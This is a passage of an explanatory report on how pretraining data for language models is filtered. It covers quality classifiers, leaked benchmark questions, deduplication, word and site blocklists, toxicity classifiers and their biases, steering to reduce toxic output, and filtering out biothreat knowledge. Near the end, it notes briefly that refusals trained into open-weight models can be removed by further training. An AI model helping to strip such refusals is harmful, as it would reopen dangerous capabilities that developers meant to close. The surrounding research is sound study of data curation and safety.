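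A filter's results depend on its method as well as its reference corpus. Lucy and colleagues also tested a filter that measures perplexity, which is how badly a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page. Its average scores by topic correlated at only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier, but at 0.86 with those of the fastText language identifier. Two developers could both filter for similarity to Wikipedia and end up with quite different corpora.

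The study simulates each filter on its own. Real pipelines combine several filters and often remove much more than a tenth of the text, so the percentages are a better guide to which writing each filter tends to remove than to how much is missing from any real corpus.

### From encyclopedia to helpful answer

By 2024 some developers were choosing the reference corpus by experiment. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a testbed, DCLM, in which every team filters the same pool of web text and trains the same model on what is left. For their own entry, they compared traditional reference corpora with a new one made of instruction-style answers and popular Reddit explanations.

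The new corpus combined OpenHermes 2.5 with text from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and vote on the answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes OpenHermes 2.5 as a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for general-purpose assistants. Li and colleagues paired the corpus with a random sample of web pages that had already passed the hand-written rules, and trained a simple classifier on about 200,000 documents of each kind.

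They then trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the pages each version of the classifier kept. The CORE score averages results on 22 tests, rescaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Reference corpus | Share of pages kept | CORE score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
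| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |

The classifier software and the 10% threshold were the same in the top four rows, so the gains there come from the examples of good text. Ettinger and colleagues later used the same two sources for Olmo 3 and added two collections of chatbot conversations. Other developers have replaced such examples with a language model's ratings.

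GPT-3's classifier gave high scores to pages that read like an encyclopedia, a book or a popular news story, while DCLM's gives them to pages that read like a helpful reply to a question. OpenAI gave even the lowest-scoring pages a small chance of being kept, but Li and colleagues drop everything below the top tenth. They also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use for picking good training data, so they judged the data by benchmark scores instead.

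### Do newer filters have the same biases?

The school-newspaper and website studies tested older filters, from models and corpora that appeared between 2019 and 2023. There is less evidence about newer filters, and when Ziems and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026, they still relied on those two studies for evidence of whom quality filters exclude.

Some evidence suggests that DCLM's classifier reversed an older preference for news. Three of the four classifiers in the website study rated news sites highest. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* rebuilt DCLM's classifier and examined the lowest- and highest-scoring pages. Many pages that scored 0% were well-written texts resembling news articles, including one about companies' donations during the pandemic, while many that scored 100% were meaningless strings.

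They offer a plausible explanation. News is common in the web sample used as negative examples and rare among answers to questions, so the classifier may have learned to treat news style as a sign of bad text. OpenHermes also contains a lot of code and mathematics, and a classifier this simple may reward strings of symbols whether or not they mean anything. But the paper promotes a rival filter, and it presents striking cases without reporting how common they are.

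In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters on web documents that software had labelled as either African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, or White Mainstream English. The filters included DCLM's classifier and several that rely on a language model's ratings. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower scores, on average, to the documents labelled African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference corpus, which is surprising given Wikipedia's formal style.

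The main weakness is the labelling. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check documents that the same software had picked out of another corpus. The speakers found features of African American Language in only 23–31% of documents with label scores above 0.8. Many of the mislabelled documents that Deas and colleagues describe were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the labels were equally poor in the main test, the filters may have rejected a good deal of clutter along with dialect.

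Deas and colleagues also tested collections whose origin was clearer. Eleven of the 16 filters rated transcripts of African American speakers' conversations above tweets and hip-hop lyrics. That part of the study had no matching collections in White Mainstream English, so it shows that the filters respond to genre within the dialect but can't show whether they penalize the dialect itself. The kind of text most likely to pass is also scarce online, because few people publish transcripts of their conversations.

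Newer filters probably still disadvantage some varieties of English. The evidence supports a narrower claim about them than about GPT-3's filter, because nobody has measured their effect by wealth, region or occupation as carefully as the older studies did.

### What the score measures

The usual explanation for why classifiers help is that they find web pages resembling the reference corpus, which is itself too small to train on. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They filtered one large web corpus with several reference corpora, kept smaller and smaller shares of the pages, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection. They then measured how well each model answered ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted the reference corpus.

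Accuracy on the science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for most reference corpora, prediction of the reference text improved at first and then got worse. With two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the whole web corpus did. If the usual explanation were right, accuracy and prediction should have improved together.

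The reason lies in what a classifier computes. An ideal one gives a page the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how probable the page is in the reference corpus and p_web(x) is how probable it is in the web corpus. Suppose page A has a probability of 4 in both, in some tiny unit. Its score is 4/8, or 0.5. Page B has a probability of only 1 in the reference corpus but 0.1 in the web corpus, so its score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The classifier ranks B far above A, although A is four times as typical of the reference corpus. To score highly, a page has to be unlike the rest of the web.

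Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one reference corpus into tenths according to the classifier's scores. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. The classifier had in effect filtered its own examples, keeping those least like ordinary web text.

They argue that this is useful because the reference text that resembles the web is probably the worse part. That may often be true, but plain, everyday prose also resembles the web. They found that the higher-scoring tenths were closer in content to the ARC-Easy questions, so some of the gain may come from making the training data more like the test.

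The same thing happened when they compared classifiers with importance sampling, a method that tries to reproduce the reference corpus faithfully. With a broad collection of instructions as the reference for good text, models trained on data selected by importance sampling predicted the reference text better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but answered the science questions worse.

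### Test questions among the web pages

If filtering favors text that resembles the tests, it might also pick up the test questions, since people post them online. Developers call this contamination. A model that has seen the answers can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every hidden question from two popular benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), in the top 5%. A developer who kept only the top 5% of pages would therefore make leaked copies of such questions about 20 times as common in the training data, or about 10 times as common at the 10% threshold that Li and colleagues used.

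The likely cause is the new reference corpus. A test question with its solution reads much like an answer on Explain Like I'm Five, with a short question, a direct answer and some brief reasoning. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier to recognise accuracy, clarity and good grammar, and it did not noticeably favour the test questions.

They also searched the training data of two earlier models from the Allen Institute for AI. About 1% of MMLU's questions appeared word for word in the first model's data and 24% in the second's, which included text filtered with DCLM's classifier. The classifier probably isn't responsible for the whole increase, because the two datasets differ in other ways and the search matches questions too generic to matter, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

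Li and colleagues had checked whether leaked questions raised the scores of a model trained on their own dataset. They removed the overlaps they could find with MMLU and with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and trained the model again. Both scores rose slightly, MMLU from 51.8 to 52.7 and HellaSwag from 77.9 to 78.4.

Both findings can be true. The classifier makes leaked questions more common, but the copies that the search could detect added little to these two scores. The search would have missed reworded questions, and it left in all the other exam-style pages. That style may matter more than the leaks, because training on thousands of worked answers gives a model practice at the format.

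### Do the noise and cost arguments hold up?

Developers have good reason to use these classifiers, because much of the web is junk and training on junk wastes money. The savings can be large. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DCLM's filtered text plus some code and mathematics. It averaged about the same score as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tests, and training it took less than a sixth of the computing power. The two models differed in more than their data, but in a controlled comparison at a smaller scale, applying the classifier to text that had already passed the rules raised the CORE score from 27.5 to 30.2.

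Nait Saada and colleagues agree that filtering helps mainly by removing bad data, but their test suggests that the classifier's scores don't simply measure how clean a page is. They reasoned that a model trained on cleaner data should predict even the dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data does. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they used the classifier's score as the measure of cleanliness. Low-scoring pages must therefore contain something that a model doesn't learn from high-scoring pages, such as other subjects or styles.

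DCLM's thresholds support the same conclusion. The classifier ranked pages that had already passed the rules, and the CORE score still rose when Li and colleagues tightened the cutoff from the top 20% to the top 10%. The pages removed by the tighter cutoff had outscored four-fifths of the cleaned corpus, so most of them were probably readable pages that helped less on the 22 tests, rather than noise.

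How much a filter helps also depends on the tests. *SmolLM2* (2025) trained identical models separately on DCLM's dataset and on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on MMLU and two science tests, while the DCLM model scored higher on HellaSwag and a test of common sense. SmolLM2's own training data mixed the two.

Godey and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence by filtering for good writing in general. When a language model judged samples of text from their models and others, it usually rated theirs higher in both French and English. On standard benchmarks, their models scored well below the others. Godey and colleagues attribute this mainly to their choice of data, though they can't rule out their training methods. A language model had also labelled the classifier's training examples, so it and the judge may rate the same kinds of text highly. Still,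 the result suggests that a filter can improve a model's prose without improving its benchmark scores.

Deas and colleagues note that the usual tests, which draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, are unlikely to contain African American Language, so removing it from pretraining data would barely affect the scores.

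## What does removing duplicates decide?

Deduplication determines how often a model trains on text that appears on many sites. It does this by comparing pages with one another, whereas quality filters score each page on its own.

Developers remove copies partly to stop models from reciting their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that one 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without its duplicates, and had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. When the duplicates were kept, 1.9% of the tokens the model wrote were in stretches of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched the training data. When they were removed, the figure was 0.19% or 0.14%, depending on the removal method.

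Training on copies also wastes computing power. Lee and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 3% of the documents in C4 and nearly 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Removing repeated passages made some datasets up to 19% smaller, and models trained on the smaller datasets predicted other text about as well as models trained on the originals, or better.

Deduplication misses some copies, partly because there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that a model trained on deduplicated text still memorised 1.2% of passages repeated fewer than 35 times, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the original text.

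### How software finds copies

Software finds exact copies by computing a short code, or hash, from each document's text, and it keeps only one document per code. This misses copies that differ even slightly. Lee and colleagues found two news stories that were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)".

MinHash, the usual method for finding near-copies, splits each page into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences found in either. Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take too much computation, so the software estimates s from a small sample. It turns every sequence into a random-looking number and records the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s, because this happens only when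 the smallest number across both pages comes from a sequence they share.

The software repeats this with many different hash functions and sorts the results into b bands of r numbers each. It treats two pages as duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability sʳ, so the chance that all b bands fail to agree is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, and

P(match) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

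*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used 14 bands of 8 hashes each. For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, any given band agrees with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The probability that none of the 14 bands agrees is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the pair has about a 77% chance of being matched.

| Similarity | Chance of a match in FineWeb |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.67 | 43% |
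| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |

Suppose a newspaper reprints a 500-word wire story. If it cuts the last 100 words, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.80, and the software will almost certainly match them. If it rewrites the first 100 words instead, each version has sequences that the other lacks, so the similarity falls to about 0.67 and both versions will probably stay in the dataset.

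### The cutoff and the surviving copy

The length of the sequences matters as much as the cutoff. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of openly licensed text from 30 sources, where two documents count as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Changing one word breaks up to 20 of those sequences, so two changes far apart in a copy of a 400-word article are enough to stop it from counting as a duplicate. With FineWeb's five-word sequences, the same two changes would leave a similarity of about 0.95, and the two versions would almost certainly still match.

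FineWeb's method also chains matches. If page A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B are not very similar. Penedo and colleagues then kept one random page from each cluster.

Other developers choose differently which copy to keep. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus that kept the most recently crawled copy, with the result that fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained. Keeping the latest copy favours up-to-date versions, but when several sites carry the same article, that copy may well be on a site that republished it years later. Lee and colleagues point out a related risk with methods that delete repeated passages within documents. These methods may remove the attribution and leave the content, because credits and source lines are often repeated.

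### Within one crawl or across all of them?

Common Crawl fetches many pages repeatedly, so a corpus built from 96 crawls can hold dozens of copies of a page. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96, working backwards from the newest crawl, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight standard tests. Models trained on the deduplicated text scored only slightly higher than models trained on the text with all its duplicates, and far lower than models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier open dataset.

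To find out why, they looked at one crawl from 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They removed duplicates within the deleted text, then trained one model on it and another on the kept text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting.

A good page that stays online for ten years appears in later crawls, so removing duplicates across crawls deletes the 2013 copy and keeps a newer one. Only pages that resembled nothing in later crawls remain from the 2013 crawl, and many of them are junk. The good page is still in the corpus, but it now appears only once, the same as a list of keywords that disappeared within weeks.

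When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates only within each crawl, they kept 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's scores. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing texts with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing texts with fewer than about a hundred copies can do harm.

FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, which gives Common Crawl more influence over the model. A page that its crawler fetched unchanged in 50 crawls can appear in FineWeb 50 times. Because the crawler prioritizes well-linked sites, it affects how often a page appears in the corpus as well as whether it appears at all.

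### What developers do now

Several more recent pipelines match across the whole corpus again. Marin, an open project, assembles its training data from 152 existing datasets, many of which overlap because they come from the same crawls. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that global matching removed 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents and 2.13 trillion of 25.25 trillion tokens. That is only about 8% of the tokens, probably because many of the datasets' makers had already removed duplicates within their own datasets.

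For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies across all their crawls but removed near-copies only within each of 32 portions of the corpus. If pages fall into the portions at random, a text with thousands of near-copies will still have about 32 left, and a text with only two will usually keep both.

Other developers keep one copy and then repeat it according to how many copies they found. *K2-V2* (2025) trained its model 3 times on pages with two to five copies, 5 times on those with up to 100, 8 times on those with up to 1,000 and 10 times on those with more. The developers chose these numbers by rule of thumb after some small experiments. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset, also repeats pages by number of copies, but found that pages with very many copies tend to be low quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese,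 capped the weight of such pages because they are often spam or boilerplate.

These schemes have some experimental support. In tests on DCLM-Baseline, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that pages with more copies were likely to be better training data, but that keeping many of the copies gave the worst results.

In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) object to leaving some duplicates in a dataset without saying so, because this "bakes a crucial sampling decision into preprocessing". Developers who later compare datasets can't easily tell whether one did better because of its filters or its leftover copies. For their own models at Salesforce, they record how many copies each page has and how many crawls and sites it appears in. They can then treat a text that appears on 40 sites differently from a page that a crawler fetched 40 times.

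### How the weight of a reprinted story changes

A corpus might contain 1,000 pages of equal length. Forty are reprints of one wire story, in which police "broke up a riot". Ten are separately written local reports, in which police "broke up a protest". The other 950 cover unrelated subjects. The best prediction for the word after "broke up a" matches how often each word follows that phrase in the training data, so it depends on how the developer treats copies.

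| Treatment | Times the wire story appears | Its share of the corpus | Best forecast for "riot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy | 40 | 4.0% | 80% |
| Keep one copy | 1 | 0.10% | 9% |
| Keep one and repeat it by K2-V2's rule | 5 | 0.52% | 33% |

Removing the copies turns the local reporters' word from the minority choice into the overwhelming favourite, although nobody has judged either account.

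Which result is fairer depends on why there were 40 copies, which the software can't determine from the text. If 40 editors each thought the story worth printing, deduplication discards evidence of what they valued. If one company owns all 40 newspapers, the copies may reflect a single decision, and counting it once seems reasonable.

### Is repetition a record of what people value?

People copy scripture, speeches, recipes and news because they think them worth passing on, so the number of copies is some evidence of what a society values, though very noisy evidence. The most repeated document Salesforce found in FineWeb, with 17,049 copies, is a menu from a newspaper archive. Most of the near-duplicates Lee and colleagues saw in C4 were template pages in which software had changed only the name of a place or product.

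Text can also be widely copied because a government has the power to get it printed. China's government, for example, directs newspapers to print articles it has scripted. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of an open web corpus that shared long passages with scripted or state-curated news. Only 12% of these documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread beyond official outlets. When they trained an existing model further on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This shows that widely reprinted text can change the stance of a model's answers, but they didn't test whether removing the copies would weaken the effect.

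Removing duplicates may not reduce state media's share of a corpus. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2, and put the number at 58 million if developers removed duplicates across the whole corpus. But removing duplicates across crawls cut FineWeb as a whole from 20 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A text's share falls only if it had more copies than the average page, so state media's share could fall or rise.

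The effect also depends on how people repeat a text. Matching whole pages removes reprinted articles but leaves a verse quoted in a thousand sermons, because the sermons differ. Lee and colleagues' other method deletes any repeated passage of 50 tokens or more, which is short enough to catch the Lord's Prayer. Neither method removes a five-word slogan unless the page around it is also a copy.

### Does deduplication change a model's values?

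Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether deduplication changes the political or moral stances a model expresses. The closest is a test of gender bias by Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*. They used the Pythia models, which come in two versions, one trained on the Pile and the other on the Pile without its duplicates. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A model counted as balanced on a pair if it gave neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

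On the shortest sentences, removing duplicates made three of the seven model sizes more balanced and four less balanced. The change was +6.5 percentage points for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and −11.7 for the 12-billion-parameter one. After deduplication, the largest model leaned further towards "she" on these sentences but further towards "he" on sentences about occupations.

Belem and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent trend. They compared one pair of models at each size, so chance differences between training runs could account for much of the variation. The test sentences also avoid words associated with either gender, so they are poorly suited to detecting the influence of any particular widely copied text.

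## What is removed as harmful, and by whose standard?

Developers use quality filters and deduplication mainly to make training more efficient. They use harm filters to remove text judged unsuitable for a model to learn from, such as pornography, slurs or advice on making weapons. The standards behind these filters often come from people who weren't developing models and had other purposes. One widely used word list came from a stock-photo company, and one list of banned sites came from efforts to control school internet access.

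### A word list from a stock-photo company

The simplest harm filter is a word blocklist. For C4, Google dropped every page that contained even one entry from Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, had compiled the list to keep offensive terms out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Its test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admits that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, and it invited the public to add entries.

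Blocking the word "sex" from a photo library's search suggestions does little harm, but filtering a training corpus with the same blocklist removes pages on sex education and sex discrimination.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Long pages fail more often because they contain more words. If a fraction p of the words in ordinary prose is on the list, and those words fall at random, a page of n words passes with probability

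(1 − p)ⁿ

If each word has a one in 10,000 chance of getting its page removed, a 400-word page has a 96% chance of passing and a 4,000-word page has a 67% chance. The rule therefore removes long articles, transcripts and fiction more often than short pages, whatever they are about.

Dodge and colleagues then used software to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of their pages may have contained slurs, which the list also targets, so 31% isn't the share of pages removed correctly.

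Among words for identities, those for sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. Most of these pages were the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

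The differences by dialect were larger. The list removed 42% of the pages that software labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues' later work suggests that such dialect labels are often wrong on web pages, so the exact rates are doubtful. But a real gap is still likely, because the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

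Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text. Shutterstock's list has a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, whose makers describe the original as no longer maintained. The new version merges word lists from around the web into more than 50,000 entries in 75 languages, which its makers are still asking native speakers to review.

### Lists of banned sites

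An address blocklist removes pages by their web address, before any software examines their text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the OSCAR corpus, based its adult-content filter on a collection called UT1. Schools usually use UT1 to control what pupils can open. Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week, using people's suggestions and automated searches. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Some are for social networks and other sites where users may post adult material, so blocking a whole site also removes its ordinary posts.

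*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks a combined list of 4.6 million domains and scores each address by the words in it, using a word list that the dataset's makers wrote themselves and weighted by severity. They also excluded Wikipedia and the paper repository arXiv, because they expected developers to add those sources separately. A site may therefore be missing from a corpus even though no one judged it harmful.

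### Classifiers and company policies

A toxicity classifier works like a quality classifier, except that it learns from text that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. The Allen Institute for AI used one for Dolma, a corpus that predates Olmo 3's. The classifier learned from online comments released by Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

The people who labelled the Jigsaw comments are much harder to trace than the compilers of the word list. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and names the dataset but not its raters. The raters matter because hate-speech classifiers tend to reproduce their annotators' stereotypes, according to earlier research cited in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026).

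Some developers disclose only that they have a policy. Google's report on Gemini mentions "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". Outsiders can't check a page against a policy they haven't seen, whereas anyone can read Shutterstock's list and object to an entry. Stranisci and Hardmeier also list ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy for filtering out harmful text.

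For Llama 3, Meta detected toxic text without removing it and later used the results in its safety work. The makers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, instead held hackathons where groups of language-technology researchers listed sites to include.

### Which people each filter removes

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl. In each sample, they found about 128,000 mentions of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and measured how many of these mentions each filter removed. Their term "post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

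| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
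| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The five harm filters removed between about 0.1% and 4% of mentions, and the two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. The figures depend on thresholds Stranisci and Hardmeier chose, but the difference is large enough to suggest that quality filters affect who appears in the data much more than harm filters do.

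Most of the harm filters removed sentences about women more often than sentences about men. This was partly because the filters worked as intended, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Crude matching probably contributed too. The five most frequent matches from Shutterstock's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", and because every sentence in the test named someone, some of the matches for "dick" may well have been the name Dick. The most frequent matches from the Hatebase list included "married to", a phrase that appears in many harmless biographies.

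The classifiers often flagged different sentences as toxic. The Jigsaw-trained classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but both flagged only about 950 of the same sentences. Perspective flagged just 459. A developer who switches classifiers therefore changes what counts as harmful, even if the stated aim is still to remove toxic text.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, which made flagged sentences about a quarter more common in the remaining text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones.

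### Mentions of transgender people and Central Americans

Stranisci and colleagues looked more closely at four filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. They collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, and compared how often each filter flagged sentences about different groups.

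The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. The other three filters showed no such pattern. Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5% of the transgender mentions, 23.0% of the cisgender mentions, and 8.1% of the Central American mentions.

These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only sentences that had already failed at least one filter. Suppose the web contains 10,000 sentences about group A and 10,000 about group B. The filters together flag 100 sentences about A, 77 of them because of the word list, and 400 about B, 194 of them because of the word list. The word list's rate is then 77% for A and 48.5% for B, even though it removes a larger share of all sentences about B (1.94%) than about A (0.77%).

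The study therefore shows that the word list accounts for most of what these filters remove about transgender people and nearly all of what they remove about Central Americans. It doesn't show that the filters remove more text about either group than about others. Dodge and colleagues' finding about sexual orientation is stronger on this point, because they compared removed pages with the whole corpus. The Central American figure is also so high that a batch of similar advertisements might explain it.

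### Would people remove the same text?

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. They also considered what harm might follow from keeping each sentence and from removing it, and reviewers of any filter could ask the same questions.

Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, but an annotator wanted to keep the sentence for people who have warts. The filters let through other text that a reader might object to, such as an instruction to turn off antivirus software before running a pirated program.

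The 88.5% can't be taken as an error rate for filters in general, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder to judge than a random sample of flagged text. The students also judged single sentences, whereas many pipelines filter whole documents, and a mild sentence from a pornographic page looks harmless on its own. But when one word is enough to remove a whole page, as in C4, a mistake about one sentence removes the rest of the page too.

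Two students from one discipline can't represent the public either, and they didn't always agree with each other. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both kept most sentences, they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa was therefore 0.46, which indicates moderate agreement. Their reasons sometimes conflicted. They chose to remove an advertisement for webcam performers because it treats sex workers as commodities, but to keep one for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it would make sex workers less visible.

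Even so, the result is strong evidence that these filters remove different text than a careful reader would, though weaker evidence about what the right standard would be.

### Does a model need to see abuse to avoid it?

Removing toxic text affects the model as well as the people who wrote or appear in that text. The best-known early evidence comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023), which found that models trained on filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtered models also did worse on most kinds of question answering.

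Li and colleagues tested what happens when developers try to correct a model after pretraining. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text from C4, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

One of these methods, called steering, changes the model's internal state while it writes. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Researchers look for a direction in that space that separates toxic from harmless text, and push the model away from the toxic side. This works badly if the toxic direction overlaps with the direction for something else. Li and colleagues define the overlap for a concept i as

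Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and, say, medical vocabulary had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units along the medical direction. In a tiny artificial model, Li and colleagues found that a concept's overlap with others fell as it became more common in the training data. They reasoned that a model that had seen more abuse would have a clearer idea of it, which would be easier to suppress.

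The results for the larger models mostly fit this account. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on prompts from ToxiGen, a test about minority groups. Lower scores are better.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
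| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic, though the gain from training on example answers was small. Steered output was least toxic when 4chan made up about 10% of the data, and became more toxic above that.

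Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like going from a choice among 14 equally likely tokens to a choice among 25. The C4 model's loss rose less, to 2.88. Weak steering did little damage to either model.

The models were small and were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what developers now use. The smallest share of 4chan text added was 5%, so the experiment can't show whether it helps to keep the few per cent of ordinary web text that a harm filter would remove. The toxicity scores also came from Perspective, so the study measures success with one of the classifiers whose standard is in question. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge a filter by the base model alone.

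### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers now filter text to keep a model from learning particular facts or skills. They worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can train the refusals away, often within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing the knowledge before training would last longer. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, which the makers of a biosecurity test had collected. They then removed every training document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% of those in mid-training.

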